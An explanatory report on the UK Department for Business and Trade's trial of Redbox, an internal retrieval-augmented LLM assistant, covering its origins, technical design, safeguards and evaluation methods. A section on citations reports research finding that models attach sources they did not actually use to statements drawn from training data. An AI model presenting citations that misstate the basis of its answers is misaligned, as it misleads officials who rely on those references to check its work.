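# The Redbox AI trial at the UK Department for Business and Trade and its evaluation

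## What was published and where Redbox came from

Redbox@DBT was a chat and document-analysis tool that the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) tested with its own staff from December 2024 to March 2025. Staff could ask it questions in ordinary English, or upload documents and ask for a summary or a particular piece of information. It ran on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. DBT took the code of an earlier tool, Redbox, from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of technical specialists at the centre of government, and then developed that code separately.

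The evaluation of the trial came out on 28 September 2026, about 18 months after the trial ended. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), a 53-page report by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers the benefits and difficulties of using the tool and what staff thought of AI and LLMs more generally. By then i.AI had retired the original Redbox, DBT had renamed its own version, and DBT itself no longer existed.

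Another ministry published the report because DBT no longer existed. On 20 July 2026 Downing Street confirmed a merger of the business and science departments, as Times Higher Education reported in *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026), and Jonathan Reynolds became secretary of state for business, innovation, science and trade. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), describes this as renaming DBT the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where i.AI had worked, went to several other ministries. The culture department took over the Government Digital Service, which had absorbed i.AI in January 2025 according to the GOV.UK page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, and the Cabinet Office took over AI adoption across the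 civil service. Apolitical's *DBT Assist*, a page about the successor to Redbox@DBT, notes that BIST has not yet renamed all its products.

### Some terms

An LLM is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, which teaches it the patterns of language well enough to summarise, redraft and answer questions. *Introducing Ask DBT* (2026), a Department for Business and Trade blog post about a later tool for searching the staff intranet, gives colleagues much the same explanation. Laing and Coyne (2024) wrote more cautiously in *Generative AI in government*, an earlier post from the same department, that the model returns what it has calculated to be a statistically relevant response, or something that sounds like a relevant answer.

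An LLM hallucinates when it presents false information as fact. A hallucinated sentence usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so a reader can catch it only by knowing the subject or checking the source. In a ministry, a wrong figure in a summary can end up in a briefing and then affect a minister's decision.

OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a British government security marking. The government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and most everyday work falls under OFFICIAL, the lowest level. Officials add SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL material that needs extra care because a leak could do real harm. At DBT, that might be a negotiating position in trade talks or papers on a dispute. Much of a policy official's reading carries the marking, so an AI assistant that cannot accept such material is of limited use to that official.

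Redbox is named after the red despatch boxes in which ministers receive their papers. Officials spend much of their time preparing the briefings and submissions that go into these boxes.

### How i.AI came to build Redbox

i.AI dates from 2023. As Bew (2024), in *Welcome to the i.AI*, recounts, the deputy prime minister set it up with 30 technical experts under Laura Gilbert, who ran data science at 10 Downing Street, and in February 2024 announced 40 more posts. Redbox began at a hackathon, a short event at which programmers build prototypes together, which the Downing Street data science team hosted. The idea came from a civil servant who attended. It was also the first AI project whose code i.AI released for anyone to copy and alter.

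In Laing and Coyne's post, their colleague Will Langdale described a civil service that produces and digests vast amounts of specialised text, which at DBT ranges from trade agreements to product safety guidance. Langdale hoped that a tool could pull together what mattered from a bookshelf's worth of documents. He asked whether it could do so faster than officials and just as accurately, which any evaluation would have to test. The Incubator for AI's *Welcome to Redbox*, the documentation published with the code, lists letters, briefings, minutes and speech transcripts as typical material. It also suggests that the tool could extend institutional memory by drawing on reports an official had read months before, and could write a first draft for that official to refine.

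Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister under Rishi Sunak, initially presented the tool, nicknamed "red box", as a way to look things up in government speeches, parliamentary records and other official sources. According to TechRadar's *UK government set to trial AI services to replace civil servants*, Dowden told the audience that the new AI systems would handle routine tasks and stay away from politically sensitive ones. By early 2025 Redbox had become a general assistant that officials could use with sensitive documents and for almost any writing task.

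Several parts of government helped to build the early version, then called Redbox Copilot (unrelated to Microsoft's similarly named product). NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes how the organisation's data scientists worked on getting the tool to give references for its statements and on making sure that the references came through correctly, which helps users catch hallucinations. Global Government Forum, an outside group, tried the tool in July 2024 by giving it ten transcripts to summarise. Its *Digital Leaders Study 2024* describes the results as generally good, with some poorer answers. This is a user's impression of a small set of documents, and i.AI told the group that the tool had since improved.

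### Why officials did not simply use ChatGPT

Text typed into a public chatbot leaves the department's systems and goes to the company that runs the service. The Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT outright, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT - Redbox* (2025), i.AI's entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools. DBT's own entry, *DBT: Redbox* (2025), records that the department let staff use public models but not share classified information with them. Under either rule, officials had to read and summarise sensitive documents by hand.

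i.AI's solution was to put a secure layer between officials and the commercial models. It ran Redbox in a government-controlled cloud environment, kept what users entered in the UK for 30 days, and closed that data even to administrators. It held one large account with each model provider, so that departments did not end up with an unknown number of small ones. Officials could upload documents up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, though not personal data, and a footer under every answer reminded them that LLMs make mistakes.

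Few departments had access, though. In a written answer to Parliament in May 2025, headed *Government Departments*, Clark (2025) listed only DSIT, the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office as places where Redbox was available, and added that DBT ran its own instance. A few weeks later, in another answer with the same heading, Gould (2025) told MPs that every business unit in the Cabinet Office could use it.

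### DBT takes the code

DBT had become involved by July 2024, lending a member of staff to 10 Downing Street to work on Redbox Copilot and start building tests of its accuracy and speed. Laing and Coyne's post from that month also describes the department's thinking on evidence. They wanted public-facing LLM tools to be tested in a small trial that randomly chose who got the tool and used everyone else as a comparison group. This framework did not strictly apply to Redbox, which was for internal use.

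The department then set up its own copy in a month. Laing (2024), in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, attributes the speed to joint workshops with i.AI, the secondment, meetings every two weeks and shared code, and argues that none of it would have been possible if the government had not published its software openly. Laing does not say exactly which month this was, but DBT had finished a three-month pilot by 11 November 2024, so the pilot began in August at the latest.

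DBT gave several reasons for the decision in its register entry. Its staff had no LLM product that they could use with OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE documents. i.AI's code was free and already mature, and senior leaders wanted to find out whether it suited the department's work. They paid for the copy out of innovation funding. DBT also did not have to choose between Redbox and a commercial assistant, because it was planning a separate study of Microsoft's Copilot and other teams were looking at models that it could host itself.

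DBT does not list waiting for i.AI's own service among the alternatives it considered. Waiting would have been slow, since that service still reached only three organisations in May 2025. It would also have left DBT with a general tool, whereas the department wanted audio input, a way to compare documents, links to internal data and to the government's legislation website, and shared document collections for small teams. For that reason, after obtaining the code, DBT developed it entirely independently of i.AI.

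The Redbox code was free, but DBT still had to pay to run and improve it. Contractors from 6point6, a consultancy owned by Accenture, made up less than half of the development team, and DBT hired a product manager through the recruitment firm Hays. Laing writes that DBT saved money by not rebuilding what other departments had already built, but gives no figure. In the same post, Laing mentions the pressure on departments to find £5.5 billion in efficiencies that year and cites the economist Daron Acemoglu to warn that AI's gains may be much smaller on complex tasks.

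The three-month pilot had 15 participants, from the offices of the permanent secretary (the department's most senior official) and the chief scientific adviser, the investment policy team and elsewhere. An adviser on company law reported that Redbox missed a theme the adviser was looking for, changes in the labour market, but found a whole set of other valid themes. Another user thought the tool worked best for someone who already knew the subject. These are anecdotes from a handful of people, and Laing calls the results early. The pilot also didn't cover OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, although handling it was the main reason for having the tool. That work was still planned for the following six months.

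### Growth and closure of the original

i.AI's Redbox meanwhile spread quickly within its three organisations. It had 2,000 users in February 2025 and was adding about 150 a week. They uploaded 7,000 documents that month, or three to four each on average, though the average hides a split: some people never uploaded anything and only chatted. i.AI listed this as a risk. Redbox did not search the internet, and users who treated it as a search engine could get less reliable answers than an ordinary web search would have given them.

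The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release announcing the closure, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* (2025), gives a peak of 5,330 officials using the tool. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page gives a figure of more than 6,000. The two figures are compatible if the larger one counts everyone who ever used the tool.

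It is much less clear what those people gained from it. Users told i.AI that Redbox helped with everyday drafting and summarising, and with searching sets of documents too large to tackle by hand, but i.AI gave no measurements to support these reports. In April 2025 its register entry mentioned a programme to evaluate Redbox and Copilot together. The Incubator for AI's *Site Map* lists four evaluations of a tool for analysing public consultations and one of a tool for digitising planning records, but none of Redbox. DBT's report therefore carries more weight than a trial in a single ministry normally would.

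In October 2025, DSIT announced that work on Redbox would stop. The announcement appeared partway through a press release that was mostly about the consultation tool and its part in the review that led to the abolition of the water regulator. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) dates the release to 16 October. Technology companies had begun to offer officials secure LLMs inside the software they already used (DSIT's example was Microsoft Copilot), often under existing government contracts. The engineers had moved on to other projects, including tools for planning and probation. A week after the announcement, i.AI published *Redbox Reflections*, a retrospective that presents five lessons from building and closing the chatbot.

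The minister Ian Murray repeated the explanation in a 2026 letter to MPs. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), Redbox was one of four internal pilots that DSIT had closed, and Murray wrote that more modern and widely available platforms had overtaken several of them.

The explanation is plausible given how i.AI had designed the tool. It had put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the commercial models because elaborate built-in instructions had confused users. Redbox therefore mainly gave users permission to use those models and a secure way to do so. Once Microsoft could supply both inside Word and Outlook, there was little reason to use a separate website with a similar model. DSIT's statement in the press release that Redbox "has now been open-sourced" could mislead, because i.AI had already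 released the code by July 2024, which allowed DBT to copy it that year.

i.AI retired its codebase in December 2025. According to Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, DBT's version had by then moved so far from the original that the department kept it going under the new name. The case for keeping it had changed, however. In 2024 DBT could say that its staff had no LLM for sensitive documents. With commercial assistants arriving in government, an in-house tool had to justify itself by doing things that they did not do.

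### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The deputy prime minister sets up i.AI. |
| July 2024 | i.AI describes Redbox as its first open-source AI project; DBT reports that it has lent a member of staff to the work. |
| Summer 2024 | DBT gets its own copy running within a month and begins a pilot with 15 staff. |
| December 2024 | DBT's main trial begins. |
| January 2025 | i.AI joins the Government Digital Service; ministers launch Humphrey, a suite of AI tools that includes Redbox. |
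| 31 March 2025 | DBT's trial officially ends. |
| 16 October 2025 | DSIT announces that development of the original Redbox will stop. |
| December 2025 | i.AI retires the Redbox codebase. |
| February 2026 | DBT announces that its version is now DBT Assist. |
| July 2026 | BIST replaces DBT. |
| 28 September 2026 | BIST publishes the evaluation of the trial. |

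## How the department's version of Redbox worked

Redbox@DBT searched an official's documents for passages related to a question, then gave the question and those passages to an LLM to write the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An LLM on its own can draw only on its training data, which may be out of date and won't include a briefing finished yesterday. RAG lets it base its answer on the retrieved passages.

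The Department for Business and Trade described the design in its entry in the government's register, formally called an algorithmic transparency record. It published the record on 16 October 2025, but the description dates from early 2025. The usage figures are from February, and the text describes the end of the trial on 31 March as a future event.

### Preparing a document

Suppose an official uploads a long trade agreement to find out when the tariff on ceramic tiles ends. Redbox's loader, which takes in files, splits the text into chunks, each short enough to cover roughly one subject.

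DBT does not say how long its chunks are. The next component, Amazon's Titan Embed-text-V2, accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, or about 6,000 words by i.AI's rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token. *Amazon Titan Text Embeddings models* (2026), documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, still recommends splitting documents into paragraphs or sections for searching. According to *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that gather information, long passages weaken the signal a search relies on, while very short ones contain too little meaning to match. However, splitting can put a rule in one chunk and its exception in another.

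Titan turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 by default) that represents the chunk's meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists even when they share few words, so a search for "import duty on floor coverings" can find a paragraph about tile tariffs. Redbox stores the embeddings in an index so that it can search them when a user asks a question.

Titan only converts text into numbers (embeddings), so other code must have split the text, possibly using the embeddings as a guide. DBT's description, however, attributes both steps to Titan.

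### Finding the relevant passages

The official now asks when the tariff on ceramic tiles ends. Redbox first classifies the request (DBT's example categories are summarisation, search and chat) and sends it to the matching workflow. A search needs only a few passages, but a good summary has to cover the whole document. Redbox retrieved passages for summaries too, and DBT does not explain how it made sure those passages covered everything important.

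Redbox@DBT also had what DBT calls an agentic element, meaning the software could choose among several tools for a given request and combine their results. Like Redbox@DBT, GOV.UK Chat, another government system, sorts requests by intent and uses Titan embeddings, but it answers the public's questions from official guidance (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

Since the tile question is a search, Titan makes an embedding of the question and Redbox compares it with the embedding of each chunk. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow, or vector, and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

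cosine similarity (A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the first number in A times the first in B, plus the second times the second, and so on. |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two vectors, each the square root of the sum of the vector's squared numbers. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), A · B is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Titan can scale every vector to a length of 1, which AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Embeddings V2 now available in Amazon Bedrock* describes as more accurate for RAG. Dividing by the lengths then has no effect, so the score is A · B.

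DBT set a threshold of 0.65, so chunks with lower scores did not go to the LLM. Here are three invented passages from the agreement, with invented scores:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Reaches the LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| "The tariff on ceramic tiles falls to zero on 1 January 2027." | 0.81 | Yes |
| "Ceramic goods qualify if their producer fired them in either country." | 0.68 | Yes |
| "Products in Annex 4 keep their current rates until 2030." | 0.59 | No |

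If Annex 4 includes tiles, the third passage overrides the first. But the third passage scores poorly because it mentions neither tiles nor ceramics, so the LLM would receive only the first two. It could well reply, wrongly, that the tariff ends in 2027 and cite a real sentence in the agreement.

### What a high threshold gains and misses

DBT's team set the threshold at 0.65, which it considered high, after what it calls intensive testing to make sure that only relevant material came back. A high threshold keeps out passages that merely share some vocabulary with the question, so the LLM has less irrelevant text to work into its answer. A threshold also lets the number of passages vary. According to *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026), always taking a fixed number of top results instead can leave out relevant items for a broad question and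 bring in irrelevant ones for a narrow question.

A threshold can make the search miss useful passages. *SeekerGym* tested thresholds of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 on Wikipedia articles. In one example, a search for the acceleration and weight of a Maserati sports car returned three passages at 0.60, one at 0.65 and none at 0.70, because even the passage with the acceleration figures scored 0.697. The researchers chose 0.65 as a compromise, the same threshold DBT used.

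That agreement is probably a coincidence, because the researchers used an embedding model from OpenAI and different models spread their scores differently. *GuidedRAG* (2026), a paper on a rival way of steering searches, treats 0.83 as a sensible threshold for the conventional system it tested. Even at that threshold, the system returned an average of a quarter of the collection for questions the documents could not answer. Whether 0.65 was strict for Redbox therefore depends on Titan and the kinds of documents officials uploaded. DBT published no figures on how often its search missed a relevant passage.

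GOV.UK Chat adds a second step that ranks more current and relevant types of page higher. DBT does not mention an equivalent. Ranking by type of page would have helped Redbox less, because its users picked the documents to search.

### Writing the answer

Redbox sends the question and the two surviving passages to Claude 3 Sonnet, an LLM made by the American company Anthropic. DBT ran the model through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. Claude writes a reply, and Redbox shows it in a chat window with references to the documents. If the reply doesn't answer the question, the official can rephrase it or ask a follow-up. Users of i.AI's version could switch between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but DBT's trial used Claude 3 Sonnet for every answer.

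DBT said it chose Claude 3 Sonnet because this was the best model then available through Bedrock. This is a little puzzling, as Anthropic had released the model's successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024. DBT's record also links to the announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the heading for the model's architecture.

The trial most likely used the older model. DBT names it in several places and takes its performance figures from Anthropic's document on the Claude 3 family. DBT probably copied the line with the link from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had used the same link after the same few words six months earlier, in its own entry for the original Redbox. That entry also lists Claude 3 Sonnet.

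Claude 3 Sonnet scored 79% on a general reasoning test and 92.3% on school mathematics, but between 40.5% and 55.1% on harder mathematical problems. None of these tests involves the work that officials wanted done, such as finding a clause in a treaty or summarising a consultation. To assess how well the model did that work, DBT relied on its own testing and on user reports. It planned to add a more systematic method later and gave Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, as an example.

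### Outside sources and planned features

Unlike i.AI's version, Redbox@DBT could also look beyond a user's own files, drawing on GOV.UK, the government's website, and searching Wikipedia live. These sources suited questions about published policy or general background, but Wikipedia's reliability is mixed because anyone can edit most of its articles. A live search also sends search terms to an outside website. For someone working on a confidential dispute, even a company's name alongside a product's might reveal something. DBT does not say which terms Redbox sent or whether it filtered them.

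DBT wanted to add several features to i.AI's code. Audio input would have needed a step to turn speech into text, because the system handled only text. A tool for comparing two documents could not have relied on just the few passages closest to a question, because an important difference might be a paragraph missing from one document. Links to internal data and to legislation.gov.uk, the official collection of UK laws, would have given officials better sources than Wikipedia for much of their work. Shared collections for small teams would have required new access rules, because each user's documents were private in the trial.

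### Where documents and conversations went

DBT kept the documents on its own section of Amazon's cloud, and only the person who uploaded a document could see or open it in Redbox. A copy of every interaction with Redbox went to Data Workspace, the department's secure data store. Members of the product team, data scientists, evaluators and relevant senior leaders could get access to these copies if they asked permission and had a valid reason.

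DBT describes the infrastructure behind Data Workspace as "air gapped", but uses the term loosely, since it normally means having no connection to other networks. Staff could reach the store from DBT's internal systems, through a private network connection and the department's login, but nobody could reach it from the open internet. The contractors from 6point6 who worked on Redbox had all passed government security vetting.

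DBT's rules were looser than i.AI's, and DBT gives no limit on how long it kept the copies. The looser rules had a practical advantage, because developers need to see a bad answer to investigate it, and evaluators learn more from real conversations than from login counts. But an answer about a sensitive document will often repeat part of it, so keeping the original file private did not fully protect its contents. DBT also recognised that the type, tone and content of someone's questions over time might identify them. It collected demographic data on users too, and said it used this only for pseudonymous reports on groups such as directorates.

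### Permitted and excluded uses

DBT considered Redbox suitable for summarising long policy documents, finding key points in guidance such as HR policies, exploring a subject through questions, and pulling together research from several sources. The department excluded real-time decisions and critical operations in which a mistake could have severe consequences, as well as tasks that required advanced reasoning, planning or decision-making.

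The last exclusion is hard to apply because combining several sources already involves judging which of them matter. An official who asks for the strongest arguments in a set of consultation responses, for example, is asking for some reasoning as well as retrieval. DBT describes no feature that would have blocked an unsuitable request, so the limits depended on users knowing and following them.

DBT also ruled out "highly sensitive or classified information", although it had approved Redbox for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material and expected people to upload trade negotiation strategies. The department presumably meant SECRET and TOP SECRET documents.

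### The safeguards

Before the trial, DBT's data protection and cyber security teams approved the system. The project team completed a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people's personal information, and another specifically for the LLM. The department's technical design authority also reviewed the plans. These reviews can find weak access controls or unsafe file storage, but not whether a particular summary is accurate.

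DBT gave users what it called "fairly minimal" training because it considered LLMs intuitive to use. New users received a guide to what they should and shouldn't do, and could attend regular webinars, read explanatory notes inside the tool and put questions to the product team in a Microsoft Teams channel. The guidance covered common errors and the possibility of bias. Officials could use it to avoid treating Redbox as an authority or giving it an unsuitable task, but they still had to spot any errors in individual answers themselves.

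DBT therefore relied mainly on users to catch wrong answers, and told them to verify everything. Checking works well for claims in an answer, but omissions are much harder to notice. To discover that Redbox had missed the exception for Annex 4, the official would need to know the agreement already or read it, and reading it would use up the time the tool was supposed to save. DBT accepted that Redbox could shape decisions by selecting and presenting the evidence, even though people made the decisions.

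Citations make checking faster and help users catch an invented fact, a misquotation or a source that doesn't support the sentence beside it. They don't help with passages that the search left out, or with unsourced statements that Claude produced from its training data. References in the trial pointed to documents, while the later DBT Assist, according to Dennen and Chernbumroong, cites the exact page.

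Research on other systems has also found that models can cite sources they did not use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used that source to produce the statement. A model can produce a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that seems to fit. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports a figure of about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Neither study tested Redbox, and the gap between their results suggests that the rate varies a great deal with the model and method. An official checking one fact needs only a correct citation. Unfaithful citations matter more when the document differs from what the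 model learned in training, because the answer may then reflect the older information.

Citations can also make people trust an answer too readily. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were chosen at random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A hurried official could therefore trust a Redbox answer more because it listed references, without opening any of them.

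DBT does not describe any automatic check of Redbox's answers before users saw them. GOV.UK Chat has such a check, as well as a filter that blocks inappropriate questions before they reach the model. The extra caution makes sense because GOV.UK Chat is open to the public, whereas Redbox's users were DBT staff who were told to verify what they read.

By July 2025 some DBT specialists were considering automating part of that work. DBT's *Strengthening European digital sovereignty with AI-powered tools* (2025) describes a prototype, built at a French government hackathon, that picks out factual claims in a text, searches the web for evidence and has an LLM score the support for each claim from 0% to 100%. The team suggested using it to verify Redbox's citations. Because it relied on web searches, the prototype would have been better suited to checking public facts than the contents of confidential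 papers.

Users who found a problem could report it within Redbox by marking the answer as incorrect, incomplete or not what they had asked for, and could add a comment. The data science team read these reports and also sorted user feedback by topic on a monitoring dashboard, which could reveal a fault that affected many people. Reports came too late to protect anyone who had already used the answer. They also depended on users recognising the mistake, so the official in the tile example would probably have had no reason to make one.

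## The trial of December 2024 to March 2025 and what its evaluation found

DBT tested Redbox with 15 staff in a three-month pilot in 2024, then with about 200 staff in a trial from December 2024 to the end of March 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published its evaluation of the larger trial in September 2026. The evaluation's figures do not appear here, so the account below draws on the pilot, DBT's usage figures and the evaluators' announced plans.

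### The pilot

DBT published comments from the pilot's users but no measurements. The company law adviser quoted by Laing called the summaries invaluable, said they saved time, and compared using Redbox to talking with subject specialists in the same room.

The adviser's remark that Redbox missed the labour market theme but found others is harder to interpret. The adviser saw this as a benefit, because professional bias might have hidden the other themes. But if the labour market was a theme of the material, omitting it was an error. DBT could have checked this by asking two officials to list the themes independently, without Redbox, and comparing their lists with the tool's.

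Another participant thought Redbox worked best for people who knew their subject, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of having specialists in the room. Newcomers to a subject should gain the most from Redbox if it can stand in for a specialist, but the least if users need expertise to steer it and catch its mistakes. Evaluators can test this by comparing new staff with experienced staff, but they need far more than 15 people.

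A group of that size can also miss fairly common problems. If one user in ten would run into a serious error over three months, the chance that none of 15 users would do so is about 21% (0.9^15). Even a pilot with no complaints would therefore have been weak evidence that the tool was reliable. The pilot could still reveal obvious faults and show what people tried to do with the tool. After it ended, DBT planned to give more colleagues access and to study what the department's different professions needed.

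### Who took part in the main trial

The trial had about 200 participants in February 2025, and around 50 of them used Redbox each day, according to the Department for Business and Trade's register entry. That averages one and a quarter days of use per participant over a five-day week. The average would be the same if 50 people used Redbox daily and the other 150 never did, or if all 200 used it about once every four working days. The department would have reason to keep the tool in either case, but in the first case it might need only a quarter as many accounts.

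The Department for Business and Trade does not define an active user or say whether it counted weekends, which can change such a figure a good deal. In the department's trial of Microsoft's assistant, average daily use was 21% of licence holders with weekends and bank holidays included and 30% without them (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025).

Participants uploaded past and possible future policies, trade negotiation strategies, product safety standards, information about companies investing in Britain, minutes and legal texts. Any average time saving across these tasks depends heavily on the mix, because an official who summarises 80-page standards has more time to save than one who tidies up minutes, even if Redbox does both jobs equally well.

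In its register entry, DBT mentions "test groups" but does not explain how it chose them. For the Copilot pilot, it gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and part of the department. If most of the Redbox participants volunteered, they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and their results may not apply to staff who are given the tool without asking for it.

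The 200 participants also had unusually close support. A dedicated team worked on Redbox every day of the trial, and any participant could message the team directly. A department would struggle to give thousands of users as much individual attention. The team's daily work also kept changing the tool, so someone who joined in December may have tested a noticeably different version from someone who joined in March. Evaluators would therefore need to know which version each result came from.

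### The evaluators' plan

DBT's own digital evaluation team of social researchers, statisticians, performance analysts and economists evaluated Redbox. As insiders, they could talk to the developers and get permission to see usage records, but the department was also judging a product that its own leaders had chosen to fund.

In the post *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, members of that team (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describe three kinds of evaluation. Process evaluation examines whether a department delivered something as intended and what it can learn from how delivery went. For Redbox, this might mean finding out whether users followed the advice to check citations. Impact evaluation assesses what difference the tool made, including unintended effects. Value-for-money evaluation assesses whether the benefits justify the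 costs.

The team announced two phases for Redbox. In the first, called exploratory, most users would answer surveys before and after getting access and keep a diary for a week. In the second, the team would compare Redbox with Copilot, using diaries and interviews from staff who had both tools, and a cost analysis. DBT's register entry also lists interviews with a sample of Redbox participants and a dashboard for tracking use.

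The date of the first phase is unclear. The post, published on 14 April 2025, two weeks after the trial officially ended, refers to the surveys and diaries in the future tense. DBT's register entry, which dates from before the end of the trial, describes the same data collection as already under way. The simplest explanation is that the team drafted the post some weeks before publishing it. A diary week in April was also possible, because DBT had arranged to keep the service running that month for existing users.

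### Surveys before and after access

The team used the surveys to find out whether Redbox matched users' expectations and whether it changed how they worked.

Surveys suit the first purpose well. After three months with a tool, people may not accurately remember what they had hoped for, so evaluators have to ask them in advance. The answers are also easy to act on. If many participants expected Redbox to search the whole internet, for instance, DBT could correct this expectation in its introductory guide.

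Changes in productivity are much harder to attribute to Redbox, because other things change over the same months. The trial ran from the weeks before Christmas to the last day of the government's financial year, and an official's workload can vary a lot between the two. Suppose participants took 60 minutes to summarise a long document in December and 45 in March, while colleagues without Redbox went from 60 minutes to 50. Redbox would then account for only five of the 15 minutes participants saved.

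Neither the evaluators' post nor the register entry mentions a comparison group of staff without Redbox, though Chivite-Matthews and colleagues list finding a robust one among the questions evaluators should ask once a department is using an AI tool. DBT favoured random allocation for public-facing LLM tools, and it could have done the same here by drawing lots among interested staff and giving half of them access in December and the other half in March.

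A lottery would have given DBT a fairer estimate of the effect, but probably a rough one, because with so few people DBT could have detected only a large effect. Suppose each group had 100 people, and the time individuals spent on the relevant tasks each week had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 60 minutes. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' averages would then be about plus or minus 17 minutes, so a real saving of ten minutes a week could easily have gone undetected. Colleagues also share their work, so someone without access might still have received a summary written by Redbox.

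DBT's Copilot pilot, which ran from October to December 2024 with 1,000 licences, further complicates the comparison because some people had both tools. Their survey before access to Redbox did not describe work without AI. If their answers changed little between surveys, Redbox might have added little to what Copilot already did for them, and someone who started with neither tool might have gained more from Redbox.

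The results can also change because different people answer the two surveys. For example, if 150 participants answer the first survey, half of them enthusiasts who rate AI 8 out of 10 and half sceptics who rate it 4, the average is 6. If only 50 of the enthusiasts and ten of the sceptics answer the second survey and give the same ratings, the average rises to 7.3, although nobody has changed their mind. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing only people who answered both surveys, but they then learn nothing about those who dropped out.

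### The one-week diary

The diary was to record what people used Redbox for, how much time they thought it saved, how satisfied they were and any risks they noticed. A diary has an advantage over an end-of-trial survey because people describe a task within days of doing it instead of summing up three months from memory.

Chivite-Matthews and colleagues say that the Redbox diary would resemble the one for Copilot, which DBT has described in detail. The Copilot diary was a spreadsheet with three sheets. The first covered the person and their job, the second listed every task for which they used the tool that week, and the third covered their experience of the pilot as a whole. For each task, people recorded the time it took and estimated how long it would have taken without AI. The evaluators tested their new questions on four licence holders to check that people understood them in the same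 way. They also asked for diaries from people who had not used the tool, because surveying only users would make it look more popular than it was.

The basic calculation is simple:

time saved = estimated time without the tool − time taken with it

For Copilot, the team then made two adjustments. If someone did not use what the tool produced, the team counted the time spent on it as a loss. It did the same for tasks that people did only because they had the tool, since this was extra work. Here is an invented example of one official's week, with all times in minutes:

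| Task | Estimate without the tool | Time with the tool | Saving before adjustment | Saving after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report and use the summary | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Draft a letter, then discard the draft | 35 | 15 | 20 | −15 |
| Summarise a paper that the official would otherwise have skipped | 40 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Average per task | | | 40 | 15 |

The adjustments cut the average saving from 40 minutes to 15. Treating the discarded letter as a loss is clearly right, because the official spent 15 minutes on it and still had a letter to write. How to count the skipped paper is more debatable. Reading its summary took ten minutes that the official would otherwise have spent on something else, but it may have improved a briefing. Counting it as a pure loss therefore understates the tool's value, while counting it as a 30-minute saving overstates it, because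 the official was never going to read the full paper. It would make sense to report such tasks separately. DBT has not said in its published plans whether it made the same adjustments for Redbox.

Errors in the diaries can matter as much as these choices. Some people in the Copilot study entered minutes where the form asked for hours, and others combined several tasks in one entry. If one of 80 people saved 30 minutes but entered 30 hours, the group's average would rise by about 22 minutes. The Department for Business and Trade checked unusual entries against the rest of each person's diary and removed those that looked like errors. It treated extreme values the same way in its "other AI evaluation analysis", which presumably included Redbox, the only other AI tool the team said it was evaluating at the time.

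Even a perfectly completed diary covers only one week, so it could miss the days of work that Redbox might save a team that analyses a big public consultation twice a year. People might also use a tool more when they know they have to record their use. There was little sign of this with Copilot, which 67% of licence holders used in the main diary week, compared with a weekly average of 64% over the whole pilot.

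Users also can't record errors in a diary if they didn't notice them. An official who overlooked an omission in a summary would record a fast and satisfactory piece of work. When DBT evaluated Copilot, it partly addressed this by watching a few staff do set tasks with the tool and others do the same tasks without it. An analyst who didn't know which staff had used AI then scored the results for accuracy and quality. The announced plans for Redbox include no such exercise. Under those plans, users judge the quality of the answers and estimate their own time savings, and these self-reports can be biased.

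### The effect of non-response

Users who return a diary may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 80 of 200 Redbox users return a diary and saved an average of 30 minutes, while the other 120 saved nothing, perhaps because they had stopped using the tool. The total saving is 80 × 30 = 2,400 minutes, or an average of 12 minutes across all 200 users.

In general, if r is the share of users who reply:

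average for all users = r × (average for those who reply) + (1 − r) × (average for those who don't)

The diaries give the evaluators the first average but not the second. With 80 replies out of 200, r is 0.4, so the average they don't know counts for more than the one they do. These are some of the possibilities, all with an average of 30 minutes in the diaries:

| Average saving among the 120 who don't reply | Average saving among all 200 |
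|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 21 minutes |
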